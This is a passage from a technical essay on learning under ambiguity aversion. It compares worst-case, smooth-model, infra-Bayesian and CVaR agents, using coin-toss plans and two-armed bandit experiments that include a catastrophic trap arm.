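After a thousand trials, the agent has almost stopped using the data, because its doubt covers every possible theory, including one that predicted exactly this number of successes but implies that the next trial will fail. The prior gave the same data a probability of only 1/1,001, so this tailor-made theory gains weight. Epstein and Schneider's likelihood test wouldn't help, because the theory fits the data better than any other.

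Zimper compares four update rules. With the same uniform prior, an optimistic rule leads to an estimate of 1 and a pessimistic rule to 0. The full Bayesian rule leads to an estimate equal to the share of doubt that the agent assigns to the best case. Only a rule by Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker leads to the true probability, but it removes all ambiguity after one observation, which Zimper considers unrealistic. He cites an experiment in which the full Bayesian rule fitted about twice as many ambiguity-averse people as the pessimistic rule.

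This is a strong objection to an agent that allows any theory, but not to every worst-case learner. If each of an agent's theories gives U a single fixed probability, the agent can't explain away the data with a tailor-made theory. Epstein and Schneider cite Massimo Marinacci's 2002 proof that ambiguity disappears in the long run when people sample repeatedly from the same Ellsberg urn.

### Plans that the agent abandons

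Data can also make an ambiguity-averse agent abandon its plans. In the earlier coin-toss example, a worst-case agent plans to play U if the coin lands heads and the opposite arm if it lands tails. Once it sees heads, it takes the sure 0.48 instead.

The reversal happens because the agent updates each distribution in its set separately and then looks for the worst case again. Before the toss, the same probability for U has to apply whether the coin lands heads or tails. A low probability hurts the agent after heads but helps it equally after tails, so the two effects cancel. Once the agent has seen heads, the benefit after tails can no longer offset the harm.

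Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, describe two properties that an agent might want. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan the agent preferred at the start, and consequentialism means ignoring what would have happened in branches that are no longer possible. They quote the economist Marciano Siniscalchi, who wrote that a modeller can have "any two out of three" from dynamic consistency, consequentialism and full generality in attitudes to ambiguity.

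Epstein and Schneider keep both properties by restricting the set of distributions to what they call a rectangular set. It must combine every allowed probability after heads with every allowed probability after tails. In the example, nature could then give U a probability of 0.4 after heads and 0.8 after tails. The selected arm is worth

½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.3

before the toss, so the agent takes the 0.48 from the start and never changes its mind. However, it no longer benefits from the hedge, which really would have given it an even chance of a reward.

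The restrictions are tighter for the smooth model. Savochkin and colleagues find that, unless one of the two stages involves no ambiguity, the model can have both properties only if φ is exponential, and only for certain second-order priors. An exponential φ isn't enough by itself, since the agent with α = 10 also drops its plan in the coin-toss example.

### How the offset keeps the plan

The infra-Bayesian update gives up consequentialism instead. Aryal and colleagues describe it for an affine measure, which has a probability distribution, a scale and an offset. When the agent observes an event, it keeps only the part of the distribution that fits the observation and adds to the offset the expected reward from the branches the observation ruled out.

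Suppose the agent planned to play the selected arm whether the coin landed heads or tails, and it now sees heads. If U's probability is 0.4, the opposite arm would have paid with probability 0.6. Tails had a probability of ½, so the offset is ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. If U's probability is 0.8, the offset is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. The scale is ½ in both cases.

| Choice after heads | U's probability is 0.4 | U's probability is 0.8 | Worst case |
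|---|---|---|---|
| Play U | ½ × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Take 0.48 | ½ × 0.48 + 0.3 = 0.54 | ½ × 0.48 + 0.1 = 0.34 | 0.34 |

The agent plays U, as planned. A final step rescales the values so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. Playing U is then worth 0.80 and taking the money is worth 0.48, so the ranking stays the same.

The offset depends on what the agent would have done after tails. If it had planned to take the 0.48 there, the offset would be 0.24 for both probabilities. Playing U would then be worth 0.44 and taking the money 0.48, so the agent would take the money after heads too. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compared this behaviour to a sunk-cost mistake. The defence is that the agent gets the value it planned for and never has a reason to pay to avoid information.

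The update becomes Bayes' rule when the agent has only one affine measure. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four two-armed bandits, where their program made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent.

### An agent that never learns

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on two kinds of ambiguity. In the first experiment, arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round in a way the agent doesn't know. Arm 2 guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and the infra-Bayesian agent always plays it, even if arm 1 does better for a long time.

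Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one corner of the range. An agent that is wrongly certain that arm 1 is better can lose 0.5 per round, when the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses arm 2 and loses at most 0.3 per round, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. But they note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the result shows that a bad prior can lead to large losses but doesn't show that the worst-case rule beats a reasonable prior.

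They call the refusal to learn "the correct behavior", because an adversary could make arm 1 look good and then lower its reward whenever the agent plays it. But an agent can learn and still be robust to such an adversary. Over a million rounds, the adversarial bandit algorithm Exp3 earns at most about 0.0024 per round less than the better fixed arm. It therefore averages at least 0.397 per round whatever the adversary does, and at least 0.697 if arm 1 pays 70% of the time throughout. The infra-Bayesian agent might earn only 0.4 in the second case.

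### The trap bandit

In the second experiment, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The published results imply a 1% chance of this on each play, and 100 rounds per run. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds.

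| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

*The Bayesian agents in the table always play the arm with the highest expected reward.*

Each play of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret. In a risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent typically plays it once, while the Bayesian with the wrong prior typically plays it about 64 times, usually until the first catastrophe. Thompson sampling barely reduces that Bayesian's regret, to a median of 595.2.

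This happens only if the prior is very wrong. Once the agent knows which arm yields more reward, that arm's expected reward is 0.7 minus 10 times the probability of a risky world, and the other arm's is 0.3. A Bayesian therefore avoids the trap whenever it gives risky worlds a probability above 4%. With even odds, it would avoid the trap about as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent has a median regret of 39.6 because it plays the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. This is another certainty trap, but testing the other arm could do serious harm. The agent would need about 300 plays of that arm without a catastrophe to make a risky world 20 times less likely relative to a safe one. In a risky world, that many plays would cause three catastrophes on average.

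### Would a CVaR agent avoid the trap?

Aryal and colleagues didn't test a risk-averse agent with a single prior, but we can work out what it would do. Take a CVaR agent at 25% with the wrong prior of 1%, and suppose it knows which arm pays more. For that arm, it puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000 per play. The worst quarter of cases contains this catastrophe and otherwise only zeros, so the arm's CVaR is

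(0.0001 × −1,000)/0.25 = −0.4.

The other arm yields nothing in 70% of cases and never causes a catastrophe, so its CVaR is 0. The agent avoids the trap even though its prior is as wrong as that of the Bayesian with a median regret of 609.6. It also does so at any CVaR level below 40%. An entropic agent avoids the trap if t is above about 0.0023, which is a very small amount of risk aversion.

The CVaR agent also behaves sensibly before it knows which arm pays more. It scores each arm at −0.4 times the probability that the arm pays more, so it picks the arm less likely to pay more. The infra-Bayesian agent does the same because its worst case is a risky world. The two agents should therefore make nearly the same choices and have similar regret, including the 39.6 in mostly safe worlds, so the trap bandit doesn't distinguish risk aversion from ambiguity aversion.

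A small change to the experiment would make the two agents behave differently. If the experimenter tells both agents which arm gives more reward and that its chance of a catastrophe is exactly 1 in 10,000 per play, the worst-case agent faces no ambiguity and plays that arm for its mean of 0.6, while the CVaR agent still avoids it. A second test could offer G and U without any catastrophes, to agents whose best estimate of U's probability is 0.65. With its level set to 75%, the CVaR agent values U at 0.53 and G at 0.47, so it plays U. The worst-case agent still plays G if it allows for U's probability being as low as 0.4.
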